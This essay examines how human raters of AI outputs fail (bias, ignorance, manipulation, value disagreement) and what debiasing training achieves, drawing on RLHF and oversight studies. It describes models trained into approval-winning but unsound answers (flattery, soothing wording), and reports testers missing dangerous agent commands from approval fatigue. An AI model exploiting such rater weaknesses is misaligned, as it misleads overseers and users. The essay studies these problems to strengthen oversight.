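# Which failures of human supervisors training can fix: bias, ignorance, manipulation and value disagreement

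## What does a human supervisor of an AI do, and in what four ways can the judgement fail?

Human supervision of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people rate, correct or approve what an AI system produces. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use many of these verdicts to train the models to produce more of what people approved and less of what they rejected. This has made the models far more useful, but it also passes on the supervisors' mistakes. Whether training the supervisors can fix those mistakes depends on why they were wrong, since someone who reasons carelessly needs different help from someone judging an answer about a drug they have never heard of.

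A supervisor is anyone whose judgement of an AI system's output is used to train, correct or approve that system. A rater is a supervisor who scores or compares outputs.

### From a verdict to a trained model

The standard way of turning verdicts into training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the team trained an existing model, GPT-3, to imitate them. Raters then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into pairs in which one output is judged better than the other. Developers prefer comparisons to marks out of ten because people give absolute scores inconsistently (*Deep Learning for Physicists*,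 2026).

The pairs go to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, r. The team fits it so that the gap between two numbers gives the chance that a rater will prefer one output to the other:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean that a rater is equally likely to pick either answer. A lead of one point means about a 73% chance that the rater picks the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of two points about 88%. Whenever a rater picks A, the fitting procedure raises r(A) and lowers r(B), and it changes them more if the reward model had scored B higher. In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to get higher scores, with a penalty for changing it too much. No person needs to read those answers. Raters preferred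 the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

However, the reward model predicts raters' approval, which can differ from the quality of an answer. The raters were about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers. If individual raters make random mistakes, the mistakes fall in different directions and mostly add noise to the scores. If many raters lean the same way, the reward model learns to score that leaning as quality, and training then pushes the language model towards it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues mathematically that, under its assumptions, a shared distortion remains after many raters' judgements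 are pooled and changes what the trained model produces. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured the size of the effect.

### What supervisors do in 2026

Paid raters still compare outputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the work of the company's crowd workers as "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Ordinary users take part too. OpenAI has used their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT as a training signal, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

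Much of the human work, though, has shifted from judging single outputs to writing down what makes an output good. For example, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries who have reviewed over 700,000 example responses. Researchers turn the physicians' comments into rubrics, lists of criteria such as accuracy, caution and knowing when to send someone to a doctor. OpenAI has also written that the physicians' feedback directly informed how it trained its models.

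Other documents cover behaviour in general. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes to the Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues. Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, so human judgement enters these rankings through the text. An error in a principle can affect every ranking that a model makes under it, whereas a rater's error in one comparison spoils one data point.

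Somebody then has to check the AI raters. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes an AI grader that decides whether responses to 596 test prompts comply with the Model Spec, using a short rubric for each prompt. To test the rubrics, people labelled sample responses as compliant or not and compared their labels with the rubric-based verdicts. Where the two differed, reviewers checked whether the mistake lay in the rubric, the grader's reading of it, or the human label.

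The newest job is approving the actions of AI agents, many of which ask permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of its plans. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate proves little by itself. The company therefore had an outside vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request per session showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check caught 89%. The testers may have been careless because they were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. Anthropic has since made the automated check the default for most subscribers, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

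### Four ways to approve a bad answer

Suppose a woman who takes lithium for bipolar disorder asks a chatbot whether she can use ibuprofen for a bad back. Ibuprofen can make the kidneys retain lithium, and a poisonous dose of lithium is not much higher than a working one. The usual advice is to choose another painkiller or have the lithium level checked. The chatbot replies that ibuprofen may raise lithium levels somewhat, that a week at the normal dose is usually fine, that she should drink plenty of water and stop if she notices a tremor, and that the decision is hers. A rater approves the answer, although it mentions neither the blood test nor the doctor who prescribes the lithium.

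The rater may be a doctor who knows all of this. When she read the question, she had a hunch that a short course does no harm. The answer agreed with her hunch, and she did not stop to ask what might count against it. Her failure is *bias*, a systematic reasoning error that a person could correct using what they already know. This kind is confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes and giving that evidence too much weight.

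A rater with no medical training could read the same answer carefully and still approve it. To him, "may raise lithium levels somewhat" sounds like a minor caution, because he does not know how close a safe lithium level is to a toxic one. This failure is *ignorance*, the lack of a fact, skill or observation without which even sound reasoning gives a wrong verdict. Good habits might lead him to notice that he lacks the knowledge and decline to judge, but they would not supply it.

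The rater may also be misled because of how the model was trained. Suppose earlier rounds of training rewarded a calm tone, a warning sign to watch for and a closing reminder that the choice is the patient's, because raters took these as signs of a careful reply. The model now produces them whether or not the advice is sound, and they win the rater over. *Manipulation* is an error that occurs because the output was selected or designed to win approval regardless of merit. Selection can produce it without anyone intending it. It usually works through a bias or gap in knowledge that the rater already had, so the same verdict can involve more than one failure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists a preference for fluent wrong answers and for long answers that look more helpful among the common errors in preference data. These preferences cause occasional mistakes when the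 model has not been trained on them, but frequent ones once training selects for fluency and length.

Finally, two raters may both know the pharmacology, agree on the size of the risk and reason well. One approves the answer because she thinks a competent adult who has heard of a risk may choose to take it. The other rejects it because she thinks the chatbot should have pressed the patient to ring her doctor first. This is *value disagreement*, a difference in verdicts that persists even when raters share accurate facts and sound reasoning. It fits awkwardly with the other failures because it is not clear that either rater has made an error, and calling the answer flawed means siding with the rater who rejected it.

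Raters may disagree for reasons other than their values. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines how physicians graded AI answers in a large set of health conversations. At least two physicians graded each of 29,511 cases, and they disagreed on 22.5% of them. For a subset of cases, other physicians had noted what was uncertain about the question. In that subset, the graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases with missing context or ambiguous wording, 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was unsettled, and 13.2% of cases where nothing was uncertain. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from gaps that a better description of the patient could close. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation, and most of the disagreement remains unexplained, so the study does not show how much of it was about values.

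### An earlier list, and the place of limited time

The fourfold division overlaps with an older one. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, gave four reasons why people may answer wrongly when a developer simply asks them which of two things is better:

- They have cognitive and ethical biases, and a direct question tends to draw a quick reaction where a considered one is wanted.
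- They lack domain knowledge. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice may take both medicine and law, and some questions need more expertise than any one person has.
- Their cognitive capacity is limited. No one can work out the best transit system for a city in their head.
- Correctness may be local, in that the right answer depends on the practices of a particular community.

Irving and Askell illustrate the last point with the trust game, an experiment in which one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back. Returning at least half may be correct in one community but not in another. An outsider who gets this wrong has usually failed to observe something, so the failure is one of ignorance. It becomes value disagreement when two communities want different things from the same model. Irving and Askell treat that case separately, asking what people would say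 if they had their biases pointed out, had access to all the world's knowledge and could think for as long as they liked. Philosophers call this condition reflective equilibrium, and Irving and Askell expect some disagreements about right and wrong to remain even then.

The list describes a person answering alone, so it omits manipulation, in which an answer is shaped to please that person. Irving and Askell discuss this later, when they explain why the problem gets harder as AI systems improve. They write that advanced systems may give answers that "sound plausible but are wrong in nonobvious ways". They distinguish this from intentional deception because a system trained on human judgements might have no notion of truth apart from what people say is best.

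Limited capacity is on their list, but it is better understood as a condition that produces the four failures than as a separate failure. We can classify a given case by asking whether more time would have prevented the error. If the doctor with the hunch would have caught the missing blood test given ten more minutes, the error counts as bias that haste let through. If no realistic amount of time would be enough, as when a rater must say what a very long program does by reading it, the error is for practical purposes ignorance, because the rater lacks an observation that only running the program could supply. Hurry also makes manipulation easier, since a quick reader has little to judge by except surface features.

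Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands shows that attention affects a supervisor's judgement. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Ignorance can hardly explain the decline, because people don't forget what a dangerous command looks like during a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue. The experiment did not check whether testers understood the commands, so it is harder to tell why they missed about 83% of them early on.

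### Training the person and changing the task

Training people can mean quite different things. Debiasing training is instruction or practice meant to reduce reasoning errors in general, for example by teaching people to ask what would prove a hunch wrong. It is for the doctor in the example. Subject teaching is for the lay rater, who needs some pharmacology, but there is no reason to expect pharmacology to help when the next output is code. Irving and Askell stress that the ability to judge an argument differs from knowledge, and they leave open whether that ability carries over between fields. Their hope comes from forecasting, where brief training in probability still improved people's predictions one to two years later.

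In practice with feedback, the rater judges a series of outputs and learns after each one whether the judgement was right. This can improve both reasoning and knowledge, but it requires known answers. Irving and Askell point out that developers most want human judgement where no other source of truth exists, because if they had one they would train the model on it directly. Raters therefore have to practise on questions with known answers, in the hope that the skill transfers to other questions.

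What developers call training for raters is often none of these. Ouyang and colleagues selected their contractors with a screening test, then gave them detailed instructions and a chat room for questions. Raters learn from these instructions what the developer wants, which may make their verdicts more uniform without making them truer. Even the gain in uniformity is uncertain, because a second group, hired without the screening test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the screened group.

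Aids change the task rather than the person. A checklist might include the question "Does this advice affect the patient's other medicines?", which would remind the doctor to check. A critique is a written list of flaws that the rater sees before giving a verdict. It might include the answer's omission of the blood test, and a lay rater would then know about the omission without having studied anything. The benefit lasts only while the aid is available, and it depends on who wrote the aid. If an AI system wrote the critique, the rater has to judge that output too.

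Critiques of this sort belong to scalable oversight, the search for ways to help people judge work they could not judge unaided. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the strategy in its *Cognitive Science* research agenda as reducing harder problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. An AI assistant may help the rater, or two AI systems may argue opposite answers in front of a human judge. All such methods rely on the hope that people can check a point they would never have thought of themselves. AISI assumes for this purpose that the quality of each output is knowable in principle, even if nobody can see it at once. The missing blood test meets that assumption, but the question of how far a chatbot should leave the decision to the patient may not.

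## How can one tell which failure produced a bad judgement?

An approval in a training set looks the same no matter why the rater gave it. The doctor with a hunch, the rater with no medical training, the rater won over by a calm tone and the doctor who puts the patient's freedom first would all have approved the ibuprofen answer. To tell these reasons apart, a developer has to change one thing about the task and see whether the verdict changes.

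### Changing one thing at a time

People sometimes change their verdicts even when the task stays the same. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as measurement and separate a rater's lasting tendencies from momentary lapses due to tiredness or distraction. A developer therefore needs a comparison group who judge the same answer twice with nothing changed. If 10% of that group switch, a test is informative only if clearly more than 10% of the raters in it switch.

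One can test for bias by giving the rater the extra ten minutes that the doctor lacked, or by asking her to "consider the opposite", that is, to write down the best case against her first verdict before giving a second. Neither adds information, so if her verdict changes, the new one must draw on what she already knew.

To test for ignorance, the developer gives the rater the missing fact without commenting on the answer. The lay rater might read that a poisonous lithium level is not much higher than an effective one. If he then rejects the answer, his reasoning was good enough and he lacked only the fact.

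To test for manipulation, someone rewrites the answer in neutral wording without changing its content. The ibuprofen answer would still mention the risk, the water, the tremor and the patient's right to decide, but in flat sentences. If approval falls, some of it was due to the wording rather than the content. But the rater might just have a weakness for soothing prose. To find out whether training selected the wording for its effect, the developer should also check whether raters make this mistake more often with the trained model's outputs than with an earlier version's.

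If two raters still differ after all this, even though they agree on the facts, they may disagree about values. This isn't certain, because ten minutes may not be enough for a rater to give up a strong hunch, and a developer cannot supply a fact that nobody involved knows.

Each test can also change a verdict for more than one reason. Extra time can correct ignorance as well as haste, because it lets a rater look things up. Asking her to consider the opposite hints that her first verdict was wrong, and she may switch just to oblige. A developer can check for this by giving the same instruction with answers known to be good. Supplying a fact may remind the rater of something she already knew, so a switch points to ignorance only if a short quiz beforehand showed that she did not know it. The developer also needs some idea of what is wrong with the answer to choose which fact to supply.

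The neutral rewrite is the hardest to get right. Removing the reassurance may make the missing blood test easier to spot, so the rewrite can also correct mistakes caused by haste. It can remove something worthwhile too, because a calm tone may be good for a frightened patient, and a rater who approved partly for that reason made no mistake. A rater who has learned about the blood test from one version cannot judge the next as if she hadn't, so different raters should get different changes. The tests are therefore better at measuring how common each failure is in a group than at explaining any one person's verdict.

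### Why labels alone cannot separate values from errors

There is a mathematical reason why the developer has to do more than collect labels. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a machine could work out what people want by watching what they do. They describe a person with two functions. The reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's reasoning, good and bad. Together they produce the policy, π, which is what the person would do in every situation:

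p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even an observer who knows a person's behaviour (π) perfectly cannot infer from it alone what the person wants (R). For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner produces that behaviour from those wants. One such planner ignores R and always outputs π.

A rater who tends to prefer flattering answers compares two replies to a request for comments on a business plan. Reply A is full of praise and often wrong, so it scores 1 for accuracy and 3 for flattery. Reply B is blunt and mostly right, so it scores 3 for accuracy and 0 for flattery. The rater may value only accuracy but misperceive it, with each point of flattery adding a point to the accuracy she sees. Reply A then seems to score 4 for accuracy against B's 3, so she leans towards A. Or she may perceive both replies correctly and value flattery as much as accuracy. The totals are again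 4 and 3, so she picks A equally often in either case.

The two explanations predict the same choice on every other pair, because both add up the same two numbers, so no number of additional labels could show which is correct. Yet they call for different training. A model that serves the rater should write replies like B if she values honesty and is biased, but replies like A if she values flattery and reasons well. A developer who trains on her labels in the usual way has in effect assumed the second explanation, since the reward model treats whatever she tends to choose as what she wants.

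Stranger explanations also fit. She might dislike both accuracy and flattery and reliably choose the reply she likes less. Scientists usually dismiss such ideas using Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. They show that the rule fails here because turning a sensible explanation into its perverse opposite takes little more than two minus signs, one on the wants and one on the planner.

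They also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than some absurd ones, such as a person who wants nothing and follows a fixed list of actions. This part of their case is informal and weaker. They point out that a sensible explanation would have to include a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But the list of actions also has to be long, and the shortest way to produce it might be to start from real wants and real flaws in reasoning. Even then, the perverse opposite would be almost exactly as short.

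The theorem applies to the diagnostic tests too, because π already includes what the rater would do with more time or more facts. Suppose she drops reply A after ten minutes' thought. To conclude that she was biased, the developer must assume that her considered verdict reflects her values better than her quick one. She might equally love flattery and, on reflection, be embarrassed to admit it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, meaning that no amount of observation can establish them. The test for manipulation also needs a normative assumption. In their formal account, a machine overrides a person's preferences when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour serves R badly, so nobody can identify an override without first deciding what R is.

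### Assumptions that break the tie

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, looked for the weakest assumptions that would suffice. They first assume that a person reasons the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough, because a perverse rater could be perverse in all of them. They therefore also assume either that the person is fairly good at getting what they want or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

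Assuming that the rater is fairly good at getting what she wants rules out perversity. But it also favours the explanation that she values flattery, because she would then be making no mistakes. Knowing what she wants in some tasks is more useful. For example, a developer could give her factual questions and pay her for each accurate reply she picks. If she still picks flattering replies that cost her money, she has a bias, and the developer can estimate its size and correct her other labels for it. The correction works only if praise sways her just as much when she judges business plans without a bonus. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

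The researchers tested both approaches on simulated agents that moved around a grid collecting rewards, each with a built-in flaw such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. A neural network learned how the agents planned and then inferred their goals. This could work better than assuming the wrong flaw, but the network planned less accurately than an exact method, and that loss outweighed the gain from learning the flaw. The agents were much simpler than people, and in one version the researchers gave the network some of the agents' goals.

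Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example that also involves flattery. Alice has a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he is betting as if he holds them, and Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds that he doesn't have the cards, or she may want Bob to enjoy a big win and believe from his confidence that he does. An observer could tell which by watching her play when she knows his cards. This uses the test for ignorance to find out what she wants, because once she has the missing fact, her choice depends only on that. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even here the observer relies on assumptions that people make about one another all the time.

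The gap between what people approve of and what they do is another source of evidence. Commenting on Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020), Sammy Martin suggested that this gap may be due to bias, because the person's underlying preferences are the same in both cases. For the flattery case, a developer could ask people which reply they would want a friend to receive and compare that with the reply they pick for themselves. This method can't detect a bias that affects both answers equally.

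Researchers disagree about how much the theorem matters in practice. In the same post, Armstrong calls it neither irrelevant nor a reason to doubt everything. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences would let an AI system make sense of everything people have written about psychology and learn to tell the two apart. In his pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for that, and the system would sort the examples correctly but get the next unfamiliar case wrong.

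A reader of Armstrong's plain-language account of the theorem objected that natural assumptions are easy to find. For example, someone who uses a kitchen knife to make a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself, is probably not perverse. Armstrong replied that each such observation rules out some explanations but leaves many others, and that nobody had yet spelled out the assumptions in enough detail to make the method work. Such observations do rule out the absurd explanations, but few people took those seriously. The flattery case is harder because some people do like praise and some do mistake it for good judgement, so both explanations are plausible.

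### Sorting errors from real differences in label data

A more direct approach is to ask people for their reasons and see whether they stand by them later. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this with natural language inference, a task in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label, giving 1,933 reasons. At least a month later, each annotator saw everyone's reasons without names, including their own, and said whether each one made sense. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own reason for it.

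In one item, the text said that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the annotators had to decide whether it followed that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator said that it did, but later rejected their own reason, as did the other three annotators. Another called it a contradiction and later withdrew that judgement too, although two colleagues found the reason for it acceptable.

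When Weber-Genzel and colleagues had annotators review their own reasons for the labels they chose, the annotators stood by 88.6% of them. Dropping the reasons they rejected raised agreement between annotators from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement reached 0.69 when the researchers kept only reasons that most of the other annotators accepted, though some of that rise results from the method, since this step removes labels that other people do not share. Even after annotators had withdrawn their own mistakes, the items had an average of 1.5 acceptable labels each. That figure would be lower for ordinary text, because people were already known to disagree on these items.

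The procedure resembles the test for bias, since it gives people time and a second look. It is less likely to catch ignorance, because an annotator who lacked a fact in the autumn probably still lacked it in the winter. If a colleague's reason supplied the missing fact, the procedure cannot distinguish ignorance from bias.

Chew and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found that the source of error depends on how errors are defined. When they judged labels against the consensus, the item mattered most. The odds of a wrong label were about nine times higher for ambiguous items, but this figure is somewhat circular because they identified ambiguity partly from the labels themselves. When they counted only labels that the annotators themselves later rejected, error rates varied widely between annotators but hardly at all between items. This second result is rough because there were only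 four annotators.

They also propose a way to check whether a task has one right answer or several: test whether particular pairs of annotators keep accepting each other's reasons, after allowing for hard items and lenient judges. If some pairs do, the group probably contains people with different standards. Those standards might reflect values, but people who share a gap in their knowledge would cluster in the same way.

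*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that plain mistakes account for a minority of disagreements between raters in the comparisons used for RLHF. The researchers examined two datasets, MultiPref with about 10,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2 with about 12,000, in which several raters judged each comparison. Raters were split on 39% of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out cases where everyone saw a tie or a slight difference. The researchers read samples of the split comparisons and sorted the causes into ten kinds, and a comparison could have more than one cause.

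| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in a reply | 14% | 24% |

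Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and that developers are wrong to treat it as noise. Their evidence is stronger for the claim about noise than for the claim about preferences. They inferred the causes from the replies, without questioning the raters or running an experiment, and agreed only moderately with one another about which causes applied. Their table can also put a preference and a bias in the same row, since a rater may favour long answers because she enjoys detail or because she takes length as a sign of care.

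Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between a standard reward model's scores for two responses was slightly worse than chance at identifying which comparisons had divided the raters. Reward models they trained to predict both the average and the spread of raters' scores did modestly better than chance. A developer could use such a model to find contested comparisons and run the diagnostic tests on those. Combining the preferences of raters who really do differ is a separate problem.

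### Asking raters to confirm their own labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives good reason to distrust a simpler check, which is to show raters their choices and ask them to confirm and explain them. The experiment tested for choice blindness, people's tendency not to notice when their choice has been swapped for an option they rejected. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After four of each person's choices, the next page showed the response they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected as better, and asked them to explain why they chose it. They missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91%).

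One participant had picked a response explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected response, which said that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

In 34.5% of the swaps, people gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they still remembered something of it, though they didn't object to the swap. In 21% they defended the substituted response, and in 35.5% their explanation was too vague to match to either response. Wu used language models to sort the explanations, so these categories are less certain than the count of swaps noticed. The page also showed only one response, whereas many rating tools show both, which would make a swap easier to spot.

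The experiment shows that confirmation of this kind filters out very few mistakes. If 10% of labels are slips, and raters overlook their own slips as often as they overlooked the swaps, they would confirm 91% of the wrong labels along with all the right ones. About 9.2% of the confirmed labels would still be wrong. The experiment does not show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, since participants made their real choices before any swap. The explanations are also poor evidence of what caused a verdict, because people can write a fluent reason for a choice they never made.

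Weber-Genzel and colleagues' method is less prone to this problem. Their annotators judged the reasons at least a month after the first round, with competing reasons in view and without being told which were their own. They rejected about 11% of their own reasons. Some of the reasons they upheld may still have been plausible justifications written after a quick guess, because the second round tested whether a reason made sense, not whether it had led to the label.

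AI raters do not remove the difficulty. Wu told fifteen language models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine of them almost always objected when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When the conversation showed only the choice, without the reasoning, four of the fifteen became much easier to fool. One of these, DeepSeek-R1, accepted the false account 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%.

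A safer check is to show raters both responses again after a delay, in a new order and with no mention of their first choice. Close comparisons deserve most of this effort. Wu trained two small reward models on data in which 30% of the labels were reversed. Reversing the labels on the clearest comparisons left the models' preferences largely intact, while reversing those on the closest comparisons nearly eliminated them.

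## How much does training reduce biased reasoning?

If raters approve bad answers because they reason badly, debiasing training can help, but only modestly. Randomised trials suggest that if half of untrained students fell for some bias, about 40% of trained students would. It is less certain how long the benefit lasts, or whether it carries over to decisions that look nothing like the training exercises.

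### What a debiasing session contains

In 1982 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff proposed four components for training to reduce bias: warn people about a bias, tell them which way it pushes their judgement, give them feedback on their own answers, and coach them through extended practice. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues compared two kinds of session that drew on this list in *Debiasing Decisions* (2015). A 30-minute video explained three biases, with acted examples, and suggested ways to avoid them. A computer game lasting about an hour taught the same material and added practice and personal feedback.

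In the game, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player looks for a missing neighbour amid a fraud at a drug company and has to make decisions that tempt people into bias. After each of three levels, experts explain the biases, and the game shows the player how biased their own decisions were and sets practice problems. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) describes one type of problem. A baker changes three of the usual ingredients in a cake, including using honey instead of sugar, and the cake turns out well. The player must find out whether the honey was the reason. The game teaches players to put the sugar back and keep everything else the same, rather than bake another cake with honey as they may be tempted to do, because only the cake with sugar could show that the honey made no difference. By the same logic, a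 doctor with a hunch that a short course of ibuprofen is harmless should look for cases where it did harm.

Each part of a training session might help differently. An explanation gives people a rule they may not know and shows them which way to correct, but on its own it reduces bias less than one might expect. Morewedge and colleagues also tested how well people could recognise the biases and tell them apart. Video viewers improved from 35 to 69 points out of 100 and game players only from 36 to 59, yet the game players' own judgements became less biased than the viewers'.

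Feedback may help because people seldom find out that their judgements were biased. The University of Queensland (2025), announcing a review of debiasing in education, said that people tend to remember only the times they were right. Practice on varied problems addresses another difficulty, that people who know a rule often fail to notice when it applies. Morewedge and colleagues point out that weather forecasters judge the chance of rain well but are overconfident about general knowledge. Despite their training, physicians, like patients, change their preferences between equivalent treatments when they see survival rates instead of death rates.

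### What a single session achieves

Morewedge and colleagues ran two experiments, each with its own game and video. One covered confirmation bias, the fundamental attribution error (explaining people's behaviour by their character when their situation explains it better) and the bias blind spot (believing oneself less biased than others). The other covered anchoring (giving too much weight to the first information one receives), representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks) and projection (assuming that others think and feel as one does). About 240 people completed each laboratory session, and four-fifths of them took another test online 8 or 12 weeks later.

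| Biases | Training | Fall in bias straight afterwards | Fall 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation, attribution, blind spot | Game | 46% | 35% |
| Confirmation, attribution, blind spot | Video | 19% | 20% |
| Anchoring, representativeness, projection | Game | 32% | 24% |
| Anchoring, representativeness, projection | Video | 26% | 19% |

These are large improvements, but some of the gain may well come from practice. Everyone in the experiments received some training, so nobody can tell how much people would have improved just by taking similar tests again. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, describe an experiment in which people who had watched an unrelated video were also less biased eight weeks later, though they improved less than people who had played a debiasing game.

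Sellier and colleagues did have an untrained group, and they measured bias without telling the students. Graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school, signed up to play *Missing*. They also had to solve a business case in one of their ordinary courses. Some solved it after playing the game, and the untrained group solved it before. The case was a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. In it, each student ran a motor racing team and had to decide whether to race despite a risk of engine failure. The story and the prize money favoured racing. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, and another, drawn to a different scale, showed the temperatures of races without a failure. Students had to compare the two to see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold.

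Of the 182 trained students, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 untrained students. Training therefore made students about 19% less likely to make the worse choice, a drop of 13 percentage points, though most trained students still made it.

The researchers did not assign students at random, so better decision makers may have signed up for earlier sessions. The trained group scored slightly higher on a test of reflective thinking, although the game may have caused that. The gap in decisions remained after the researchers adjusted for this score, grades and other differences. It was wider among the 50 students who played the game within a day of the case, with 50.0% of the trained and 85.7% of the untrained choosing to race. These students should have been much alike, since they signed up for such close dates. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, which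 makes a chance result more likely.

The students also wrote down their reasons, and those who had been trained gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, against 2.07) but hardly any more arguments against it. Training seems to have made them less inclined to build a case for the option they favoured, without making them much better at finding evidence against it. But written reasons are weak evidence of how someone decided, as Wu's experiment with swapped choices showed.

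Another possible explanation is that training merely made students more cautious. Withdrawing was both the right choice and the safe one, so more cautious students would have looked less biased. Sellier and colleagues checked whether trained students withdrew because they felt less confident, and found that this did not account for the result. But confidence is an imperfect measure of caution, since a person can be sure that the safe option is best.

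The sample in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) included 116 master's students and 56 professionals who assess threats such as floods and terrorism for a European government, more than half of all such analysts in the country. The training session took about 40 minutes and consisted of a short lecture followed by the racing case, this time as a group exercise. Participants answered questions about national risks and unrelated subjects before and after the session.

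Training was followed by similar falls in confirmation bias among the analysts and the students. On a scale from 0 (no biased answers) to 1 (all answers biased), the analysts still averaged more than 0.35 afterwards. Half the participants received the two sets of questions in reverse order, so an easier second set cannot explain the fall. Practice might explain it, because there was no untrained group for comparison. The researchers also did not test anyone again later, so it is unclear whether the improvement lasted. The analysts were less biased than the students even before training, including on subjects unrelated to their work, which the researchers had not expected. Years of assessing risks may improve reasoning in general, or the job may attract people who already reason well.

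### The average across many trials

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) found 54 randomised trials of debiasing in education, with 10,941 participants. The researchers combined results from 41 studies to estimate how much less often trained students commit a bias than students in a comparison group. The average effect was g = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39).

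g is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.26 means that the average trained student does better than about 60% of untrained students, where 50% would mean no effect. By the same calculation, a bias that affects 50% of untrained students would affect about 40% of trained ones, the figure given at the start of this section, or between 35% and 44% given the confidence interval. Sellier and colleagues' result is about a third of a standard deviation, close to the average effect.

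The true average may be smaller. Swaryandini and colleagues judged that every trial had an unclear or high risk of distorted results because of how researchers ran or reported it. They also found some risk of publication bias, which occurs when successful trials are more likely to be published than unsuccessful ones.

Some biases respond to training better than others. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a blog post about the review by two of its researchers, describes confirmation bias as "almost impossible to budge". Students could understand the bias and still look for information that agreed with them. Overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback. Games worked better than lectures, and teaching several biases together worked better than teaching one at a time. The review itself lists representativeness among the biases that seemed hard to overcome.

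This is discouraging for the doctor with the hunch, whose failure was confirmation bias. It also conflicts with Morewedge and colleagues' finding that training clearly reduced confirmation bias and reduced representativeness most. Different methods may explain part of the conflict, since the review compared trained students with a control group, while Morewedge and colleagues compared people before and after training. Their games may also have offered more practice and feedback than a typical lesson. Until someone tests the same training both ways, the review's lower estimate is safer to plan with.

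### Training forecasters

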